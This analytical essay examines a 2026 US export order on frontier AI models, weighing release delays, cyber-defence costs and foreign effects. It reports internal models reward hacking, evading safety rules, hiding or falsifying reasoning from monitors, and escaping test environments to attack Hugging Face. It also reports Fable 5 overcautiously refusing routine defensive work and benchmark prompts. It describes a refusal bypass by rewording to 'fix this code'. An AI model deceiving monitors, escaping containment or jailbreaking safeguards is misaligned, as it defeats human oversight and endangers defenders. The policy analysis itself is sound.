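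A comparable figure for the developers requires some assumptions. Anthropic's delay before Fable 5 accounts for 63 to 105 days, depending on the starting point. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Counting from the planned release until OpenAI's customers got GPT-6.2 gives 47 days if the planned date was 1 October and 17 if it was 31 October. The developers' total is therefore 80 to 152 model-days, excluding Anthropic's unnamed models, which have no known dates, and the model it has not yet begun to train.

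| Assumption | Government | Developers | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials caused the whole GPT-5.6 delay | 31½ | 80 to 152 | 17% to 28% |
| OpenAI would have run the same preview anyway | 18½ | 93 to 165 | 10% to 17% |

On these figures, the government caused between a tenth and a little over a quarter of the lost general availability, all of it in June and July. It also had a large part in deciding which organisations got Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which is not included in the calculation. A model-day is a crude unit, because losing a model that people have built into their work does more harm than waiting for a new one. The 18 days without Fable 5 may therefore have harmed customers more than a longer wait for GPT-6.1.

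### Delays that the public cannot see

The voluntary review could add delay that a comparison of launch dates doesn't show. If a developer gives officials a model for 30 days before announcing it, customers see an ordinary launch. A full 30-day delay for each of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 would add 60 model-days, nearly twice the visible delay attributed to the government. If officials kept to the order's window, the review could not have added much more than that for those two models, because developers can run their own pre-launch tests while officials run theirs.

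Developers may also hold models back because they expect the government to intervene. Anthropic is the most plausible example. It lost 18 days of sales in June because of a reported jailbreak, and when Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them. That gives Anthropic good reason to wait for better safeguards against misuse before it releases a stronger model, even if no official asks it to. Amodei presented the current pause as Anthropic's own decision, and he may be right about his motives, but the June order changed the consequences of a mistake for the company.

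The same suspicion fits OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 less well. If OpenAI had mainly feared officials' reaction to a dangerous cyber model, it would have had a similar reason to hold back GPT-6.2, which it rated Critical but released to paying customers on the first day. The accounts of GPT-6.1 describe a model that acted without authorisation, which would concern a developer regardless of government scrutiny. If the whole GPT-6.1 delay were nonetheless attributed to expected intervention, the government's share would rise to about 43%.

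A company that already wants a cautious launch may welcome a request from officials, because it can then tell impatient customers that the decision was not its own. OpenAI's public objection makes this unlikely for GPT-5.6, at least for the size of the preview. Private emails about the launch date would be much better evidence than public statements, but neither the companies nor the government has released any.

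### Models that may stay inside the companies

The largest loss of availability may involve models that are never scheduled for release. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed they could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others questioned whether to train new ones.

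The employees worried mostly about control. Sources told Mills that the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Training rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers have often monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write before acting. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

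These accounts are anonymous, and Mills did not say how many employees held each view. Some of them thought the problems were fixable. Both companies had also released new frontier models that month, so the concerns had not stopped every launch. But the companies' replies partly support the report. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

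Anthropic's spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack on Hugging Face involved unreleased OpenAI models, so withholding a model from customers would not have prevented it. Mills described a possible compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal but sell products built on them for science, mathematics and business. Customers would get some of a model's results without free use of the model, and officials would have no launch to stage.

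## Whether withholding models weakens cyber defence

Two days after Commerce's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, a group of security professionals told the government that it had made the country easier to attack. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, who now works for the start-up Corridor, organised their open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. SC Media, a trade publication, dates the letter to 14 June 2026.

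The list of signatories grew quickly. Turner counted more than 50 (*Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*). There were about 100 on 15 June (Kahn, *‘Fix this code’*, 2026) and nearly 150 on 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). When SC Media counted 126 signatories, at least 26 were current or former heads of corporate security and 21 were chief executives. Many signatories worked for companies that sell security products, some of which presumably depend on models like these.

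Their argument went roughly like this:

1. Defenders need the most capable models to find and fix flaws before attackers use them.
2. Attackers have models that are nearly as good, including Chinese open-weight models that Commerce cannot recall.
3. The behaviour Amazon reported was secure code review, which is ordinary defensive work.
4. The order therefore hurt defenders more than attackers.

The signatories asked for rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and for restrictions no wider than public safety requires.

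### What Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do

Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who described the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 would not look for security problems in the code, but it produced patches when the researchers wrote "fix this code" instead. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, which took several more steps and was partly done by hand.

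A script that tests a patch usually has to try to trigger the flaw. Suppose a program crashes when it receives a message of more than 1,000 characters. The patch adds a length check, and the test sends 1,001 characters to see whether the program still crashes. Anyone can crash an unpatched copy by sending the same message, so the test is also a basic proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw is real.

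This probably explains why Moussouris saw routine testing while people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that they centred on proofs of concept.

The signatories were therefore right that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work, but the answers could still help an attacker, because a patch points to the flaw it repairs. In October, *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, described an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used Firefox's security fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 to build and needed only one click from the victim.

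Moussouris also wrote that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only make the model less useful for defence. She was partly right, because Anthropic's new classifier blocked almost every use of the reported technique but also flagged harmless work more often. After Fable 5 returned, she objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine debugging is the daily work of defence.

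She had some interest in the outcome. Anthropic had picked her to read the report, her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities, and she signed the open letter. But she was also criticising the Commerce Department, where she sits on an advisory committee. Officials have not published a technical response to her criticism. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat".

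In Anthropic's comparison, all eight other models reproduced the report's one exploit demonstration. This supports her on one point, since it is good evidence that the task was easy, but a test that every model passes cannot show which model is the most dangerous. Some of the flaws were also publicly known, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Anthropic ran the tests itself and did not report how many attempts each model needed.

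Amazon's report may not have been the only one. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions another researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release, but adds that no outside research had found a way past the safeguards around hacking.

### How far behind attackers' models are

The signatories wrote that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind" the best American ones. Several measurements support this claim. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI has estimated the gap in both cyber skills and general ability.

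| Source | Comparison | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Leading open-weight models on an index of general ability | 4 months on average |

UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and frontier models' cyber capabilities through most of 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. Officials could have known its rough size before the order, because UK AISI's Andrew Strait said on 4 June, eight days earlier, that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

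But until open-weight models catch up, attackers who rely on them have weaker tools. If the gap stayed between four and seven months, an open-weight match for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, would have arrived between early August and early November. UK AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

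A joint test in July showed how much the gap could matter. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July and was about to publish as open weights. One test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The other was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* gives the results.

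| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Averages understate what a patient attacker could do with Kimi K3, which finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. They would also be cheap, since UK AISI estimated that one full run on the weaker GLM-5.2 cost about $46. On a well-defended network, though, nine failed attempts would probably set off alarms. The simulation doesn't account for this because it has no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alert.

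One clear advantage of open-weight models for attackers is that nobody can make them refuse. UK AISI could usually get round refusals by DeepSeek's V4-Pro just by asking again. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model turned down most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit in ten longer tasks.

GLM-5.2 also came out on 16 June, four days after the order. On 12 June, an attacker who could not get past an American model's safeguards had to use a model even weaker than GLM-5.2. It was therefore fair to call these models "nearly as good" for the tasks in Amazon's report, but not for complete exploits and long attacks.

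### What Mythos-class models do better

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated network attacks, Kahn reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to complete one of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. By late July, four publicly available closed models had completed the simulation called The Last Ones. Anthropic had lost most of its lead on this kind of test by the time of the order.

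CAISI's own measurements show a clearer difference in exploit development. The figures below are percentages. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hacking puzzles.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |

In ExploitBench, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the patch that fixes it. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw is worth up to 16 marks, on a scale that runs from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview earned about 40% more marks than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the puzzles, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

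The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and weaponising them. CAISI's results are consistent with that claim for many hacking tasks, but not for building exploits. Anthropic has also said that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. But CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so its scores show what an attacker could do after defeating the classifiers, not what an ordinary customer could do.

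Attackers need a working exploit. Defenders can often repair a flaw without one, but they use exploits to decide what to repair first. Scientific American reported that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, tested Mythos on its own live code and said the model could chain minor bugs together and write code to check whether they were exploitable. That would help a company with thousands of possible flaws and too few engineers. Still, Mythos's clearest lead is in writing exploits, which is probably worth more to attackers than skill at finding flaws.

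### What defenders lost in June

The best evidence that defenders benefit from stronger models comes from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It said that Mythos Preview had helped it find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Earlier work with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had uncovered 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. The stronger model probably accounts for much of the difference, but the comparison was not controlled. Mozilla may have searched longer or more widely the second time, and the two figures may not count the same kinds of bug.

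Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said the open letter's statements "contradict each other", according to SC Media. If other models can do what Fable 5 does, defenders could have switched to them and lost little. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down Mythos' offensive abilities after earlier presenting them as a threat.

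The signatories could reply that models that perform equally well on Amazon's tasks may still differ on harder ones, where defenders need the best model available. But they would then be giving up part of the claim that attackers lost nothing, because attackers would also want the best model for the harder tasks.

Korman's objection is largely correct for Fable 5, because Opus 4.8, which had already been answering Fable 5's cybersecurity requests, stayed online. The signatories themselves joked about how aggressive Fable 5's protections were, and CyberScoop reported that security workers could not get it to do basic defensive tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 also refused some independent evaluators' prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, and did so 100% of the time on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Defenders therefore lost little specialised help, though they did lose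 a better general programming model that could have helped them write safer code.

Losing Mythos 5 was more serious, because the roughly 200 members of Project Glasswing had been using it without the cyber safeguards. Korman pointed out that most defenders would not have had access to it anyway. The loss did affect important defenders, which partly answers his objection, but it was brief. They could also fall back on Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker in Anthropic's tests.

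A better argument for the signatories is that developers who expect punishment when a model helps someone find a flaw have a reason to remove that ability or block it more often. Stamos told Axios that officials had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Fable 5's new classifier is one example of increased blocking. Its false alarms continued after the 18½-day outage ended, and they may well do more harm than the outage did to small organisations that will never qualify for Mythos.

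Moussouris compares this with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and browsers shipped with weak ciphers that attackers could break. She also helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members adopted controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they also applied to people who were reporting flaws or responding to attacks.

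Both cases show that controls on security tools can hurt defenders for years. But strong encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that builds exploits is as useful for attack as for defence. Encryption software also spreads by copying, whereas a company can monitor a hosted model and switch it off. Intrusion software is a closer comparison, because attackers and defenders used the same techniques.

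### A worked example

The disagreement comes down to a comparison of two quantities:

Net effect of a restriction = (attackers cut off × extra harm each would have done) − (defenders cut off × extra harm each would have prevented)

"Extra" means compared with the next-best model that the same person can use. A positive result means the restriction improves security. The numbers below are invented and cover one month without a model. At the start, 20 attackers lose the model, and each would have used it to do an extra $1 million of damage. A thousand defenders also lose it, and each would have used it to prevent an extra $50,000 of damage.

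| Case | Attackers' extra harm avoided | Defenders' extra prevention lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Users install every patch in time | 20 × $1m = $20m | 1,000 × $50,000 = $50m | −$30m |
| B. Users install only 30% of patches in time | $20m | 1,000 × $15,000 = $15m | +$5m |
| C. Like B, but attackers have a better substitute that defenders may not use | 20 × $0.5m = $10m | $15m | −$5m |
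| D. Like A, but the 100 most important defenders keep the model | $20m | 900 × $20,000 = $18m | +$2m |
| E. Everyone has an equally good substitute | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer differs between cases A and B because of slow patching. Finding a flaw prevents damage only after someone fixes it and users install the fix. With these numbers, the restriction does more good than harm only if users install fewer than 40% of patches in time.

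When patches are installed slowly, a defender's discovery can do more harm than good at first. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it and attack everyone who has not installed it, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. If that damage exceeded what the patch prevented during the month, the defenders' side of the calculation would be negative. Patching looks better over a longer period because a repaired flaw normally stays repaired, so a fix that prevents little damage in June may prevent a great deal by December.

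Case E puts numbers on Korman's objection. Good substitutes reduce a restriction's effect on both attackers and defenders, so they do not by themselves show that the restriction is harmful. They show this only if attackers can use substitutes that defenders cannot, as in case C. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders are "bound by policy" and attackers are not. A hospital, for example, may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model, or lack the engineers to run one. Not every defender has these limits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

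In case D, the 100 most important defenders account for $32 million of the $50 million in prevention, or $320,000 each. Letting them keep the model turns a $30 million loss into a $2 million gain, as long as no attacker gets in through one of them.

The government's actual interventions differ a good deal on this measure. The ban on Claude in federal agencies cut off no outside attackers, so it could only weaken cyber defence, although the government defended it on other grounds. The April objection to 70 more Mythos users kept out 70 defenders and any attackers who might have gained access through them. The export order started close to case A, because it cut off almost everyone, including the selected defenders. After 26 June it looked more like case D, because more than 100 American organisations were using Mythos 5 while the public waited for Fable 5.

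### The security case for restriction

Officials had to decide in June without knowing how well Fable 5's safeguards would hold. Anthropic had combined several protections, including the classifiers, training the model to decline dangerous requests and analysing patterns of misuse afterwards. But it had also said that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Within days of the launch, Amazon used three words to get round part of the protection. The bypass reported to the government was minor, but officials could not be sure that the next one would be.

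Waiting for proof would have made sense only if a mistake would do little damage. Suppose that an outage costs defenders $30 million, and that a universal jailbreak used by criminals would do $3 billion of damage before anyone noticed. On those invented figures, shutting the model down is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the jailbreak by more than one percentage point. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

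The argument weakens over time because testing gives officials a better estimate of the probability. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly even of the old safeguards. If the researchers had reached that view in the first few days, officials would have needed another reason to keep Fable 5 offline for two more weeks, such as agencies needing time to secure their own systems.

Some misuse is also irreversible. A company can switch off a hosted model, but it cannot take back an exploit the model has already written or data stolen with its help. Rival developers can also keep a model's answers and train their own models on them, which is known as distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Fable to improve Kimi K3. If a company publishes the resulting model's weights, it cannot withdraw whatever cyber skill the model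 has learned. UK AISI describes open-weight models with strong cyber skills as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so anyone training on Fable's answers would collect many good examples of programming but very few of hacking. If that is right, keeping cyber skills behind classifiers or limiting them to a short list of users denies attackers the current model and also slows the development of their future ones. But this is a guess about how Moonshot trained its model, and the accusation of distillation is unproven. Kimi K3 might score badly simply because building complete exploits is hard.

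A limited release can also give defenders a head start. UK AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time", in which defenders can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic used this reasoning for Project Glasswing in April. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a version of it in a letter warning that there was "a limited window" to strengthen defences (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*).

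The signatories also wanted AI companies to provide their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers, and wanted governments to help coordinate and pay for defence, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Some signatories would presumably receive some of this government funding, but they were warning about products that they and their competitors sell, which makes the warning more credible.

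The head start is as good a reason to give the strongest version of a model to as many vetted defenders as possible as it is to restrict the public version. By that reasoning, the first two weeks of the export order were a mistake, because no Glasswing member could use Mythos 5. Members lost about 7% to 11% of a preparation time of four to seven months, though Mythos Preview made up for much of the loss. The same reasoning counts against the April objection, unless the 70 organisations were likely to leak or misuse the model.

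A head start also has to last long enough for defenders to use it. OpenAI's 20 or so partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before everyone else, and in that time they would have had to find flaws, write patches and get customers to install them. More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model, which suggests that finding flaws was not what held defenders back.

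The federal clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June was meant to check reported flaws and decide which to repair first. In a July post, *All that Glitters is Not Patched*, Moussouris asked whether it would close the gaps in that process. UK AISI had recommended basic measures in response to Mythos Preview, such as regular security updates, access controls and logging, which do not require a frontier model.

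After July 2026, critics had less reason to doubt that AI models' success in UK AISI's simulations would carry over to real networks. Crellin reported that AI models had escaped from test environments and breached several organisations, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) linked the August letter to such breaches. Hugging Face has capable engineers, but according to The Decoder they still had to work hard to fend off the attack.

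These incidents are a stronger argument for controlling powerful models strictly than for withholding them from customers, because the developer was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face internally. But they are also evidence of what a criminal could do with a similar model that had no working safeguards. Officials said they feared this outcome from a jailbroken Fable 5.

Attackers may also adapt faster than defenders when both have the same tools. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities as open weights, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If so, releasing a model to everybody at once initially favours attackers, even if defenders benefit more in the long run. This is case B, which is probably the more realistic case for many hospitals and local utilities.

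### Evidence from the outage

Neither side has produced figures on how the outage affected security. Moussouris wrote in July, without giving data, that it had inconvenienced Chinese developers but not slowed them down, because they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. Officials have not named an attack that the order prevented, and the signatories of the open letter have not named one that it allowed.

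Even good records might not show how the outage affected cyber defence. Fable 5 was offline for about 18½ days, and an attacker who missed a chance in June could have taken it in July. A flaw that a Glasswing member failed to find during the outage might not lead to a break-in for months, or at all. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview all remained available, and GLM-5.2 came out on the fifth day of the outage, so a rise or fall in attacks during those weeks could have had several causes.

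Glasswing's members could still provide some evidence by publishing how many serious flaws they found and repaired each week before, during and after the loss of Mythos 5. A sharp drop in the second half of June would support the signatories, while little change would suggest that Mythos Preview was an adequate substitute. Anthropic could also publish how many accounts it blocked for attempting cyberattacks with Fable 5 in the model's first four days on sale, which would give a rough idea of how many attackers the order cut off.

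## How limits on foreign access affect allies, foreign staff and rival suppliers

A limit on foreign access can weaken American security even if every American defender keeps access to the model. Allied banks and utilities lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and foreign-born engineers lose access to the systems they help build. Customers abroad also gain a reason to choose a supplier whose service Washington cannot block. Foreign governments reacted strongly to Commerce's June order, but several of the plans they cited in response predated it. There is little evidence that customers changed suppliers because of the order.

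### What allied defenders lost

Attackers can break into a poorly defended company abroad and use its connections to reach an American one. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the failure of major European banks would hurt the United States, because American cyber defence depends on foreign counterparties being protected too. By his reasoning, an export control that keeps the best tools from those banks partly defeats its own purpose.

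After the order, Project Glasswing's foreign members had only the slightly weaker Mythos Preview. The British government spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but this early access did not protect Britain from losing the finished product.

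Bracy reported that the Labour MP Al Carns said British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5, though he named none. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations abroad can have come to depend on it. Most of the alarm was about what the US government might switch off next.

G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said access was in both sides' "mutual interest", and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).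 Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that democracies needed unrestricted access to protect their critical infrastructure.

Delegations at the G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use restricted American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that Macron expected progress within weeks. But the summit ended without an agreement, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

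Commerce lifted the controls two weeks later, which restored foreign customers' access to Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. According to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, the European Commission said on 1 July that it was still seeking access to Mythos through Glasswing and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati minister, asked for strategic partners to be included in the process so they could apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

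British officials grew more worried in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, which had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Only vetted American organisations received the model at first. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment.

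The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so the United States had not imposed a general ban on British testing. If officials did make the request, they also put at risk testing that was useful to the United States. In June, the institute had found progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, the kind of weakness American officials said they feared.

### What governments said and what they did

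Many of the reactions used the word "sovereignty". Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 14 June that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Macron promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down. But most of the concrete plans were already under way.

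| Measure | Timing | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| British sovereign AI funding of £1.6 billion | A minister cited it on 16 June, but the fund that provides £500 million of it was already before the Lords on 1 June | Planned spending that predates the order |
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | Early June, before the order | Proposals for chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software |
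| Canada's national AI strategy | The same week as the order | A stated aim of giving Canadians a choice of tools |
| More French funding for AI | Macron promised it on 17 June | A stated intention |
| European signatures on Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains and critical minerals | Late June, after the order | A formal step towards the United States |
| British review of the risk of losing access to frontier models | August | An instruction to officials |

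The British government says its fund is not designed to achieve "total UK self-sufficiency" (Hansard, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). In the same period, a group of British defence and industrial companies, including BAE Systems, announced plans for what they called a fully sovereign frontier model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the London defence think tank RUSI. RUSI doubted whether such projects would bring real independence.

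Pax Silica is the clearest change in behaviour after the order, and it brought Europe closer to Washington. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that the governments were working with the American system where they could and building "around what we can't". Cohere gains from this approach because it sells an alternative to American models, but his description fits the measures in the table better than talk of a break with the United States does.

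Sharinee Jagtiani, an analyst at the German Marshall Fund, called this approach "managed interdependence" in Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Building a competitive frontier model takes years, but governments could reduce their exposure much sooner by contracting with several suppliers. However, if those suppliers were all American, the contracts would not protect against an order covering all of them.

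### Foreign staff

Anthropic's foreign employees had no access to either model for two weeks. That was probably too short for anyone to move country or for a company to change how it hires. The longer-term danger is that employers and researchers will start planning for another order.

Suppose four of the ten engineers on a safeguards team hold temporary work visas. An order like the one in June would bar all four from the model, because the law treats giving them access as an export. If one of them is the team's only specialist in a particular attack, that part of the work stops. A manager who has been through this may then give critical jobs only to citizens and permanent residents. Talented engineers who expect to be kept off important work may prefer employers in London or Toronto, and American developers would lose people who make their models safer.

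HSF Kramer noted that, for customers with multinational teams, staff in the United States may be able to use a model but not share it with foreign colleagues, even those in the same office. The best-documented case is Legion LegalTech, which sued because its Canadian developers lost access.

No public figures show that researchers left American AI companies or turned down jobs because of the order. It would help to compare measures such as foreign candidates' acceptance rates and transfers to offices abroad before and after June. Anthropic's revised privacy policy could help it exclude foreign users without shutting out Americans. That would make a future order less disruptive for most customers, but it would also make a lasting exclusion of foreign staff more practical.

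The government has reason to worry about foreign staff. An employee who can copy a model's weights can do far more damage than a customer who sends prompts, and a foreign intelligence service may put pressure on a foreign employee's family at home. But citizens can leak secrets too, and a company can limit access to the weights to a few people of any nationality while still letting other staff use the model.

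### Customers and rival suppliers

Macron warned American companies at the G7 that nobody would buy their AI if it could be shut off at any moment. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American he feared Chinese companies would "storm in" and capture the market. An open-weight model would protect a customer against a sudden cut-off by either Washington or Beijing.

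Demand for Chinese models appears strong. RUSI reported that Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national AI programme was building on it. Huawei was marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. But RUSI did not attribute any of this to the June order, and it is impossible to tell from a download count who uses a model or what they used before.

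Price may also explain why foreign customers switched to Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on an Axios report, American businesses were also adopting Chinese models because they were much cheaper, and few of those businesses can have been worried about a ban on foreigners. Moonshot also released its strong Kimi K3 model on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 had returned. A jump in Chinese market share that summer would therefore be hard to attribute to the order. Foreign customers who lost Fable 5 did not need a Chinese replacement, because Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's models stayed available. No published measurement isolates customers who left American suppliers because they feared losing access.

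Chinese supply also carries political risks. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including advanced AI models, to its export-control list. Chinese companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which found no precedent for such an interim requirement. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft's thresholds include 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards.

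The ministry said the controls would not cover access through apps and APIs, the kind of access that Commerce's June letter restricted. If China adopts the draft and applies it to published weights, foreigners could still send prompts to its best models but might not be able to download them. They would then depend on Chinese servers as they now depend on American ones. Models they have already downloaded would keep working but gradually fall behind newer ones.

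### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Swire compared the June order with American controls on encryption in the early 1990s, when the government classed encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. A company could usually get permission to export a mass-market product only if its keys were short enough to break.

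Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced an American edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers of the time to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. Many Americans got the weak edition because downloading the strong one required proof of eligibility. As with Fable 5, a rule about foreigners also affected Americans because the company could not easily tell the two groups apart online.

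The weak keys also became part of SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic. A browser and a server start each connection by agreeing on an encryption method. SSL's designers included "export-grade" methods so that American servers could communicate with foreign browsers.

Export controls on encryption became harder to defend during the 1990s. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, American exporters lost business, and online shops needed to protect their customers' card numbers. Programmers had already spread strong encryption code over the internet, and some went to court to argue that publishing it was protected speech. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in 1996. In January 2000, the department let companies export most retail encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review.

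But the export-grade methods stayed in much of the world's software. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks that used them.

In the FREAK attack, an attacker positioned between a browser and a server changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. A server that still supported it replied with a weak 512-bit RSA key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not asked for one. The attacker could work out the matching private key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Servers often reused the same key, so one calculation could expose many connections.

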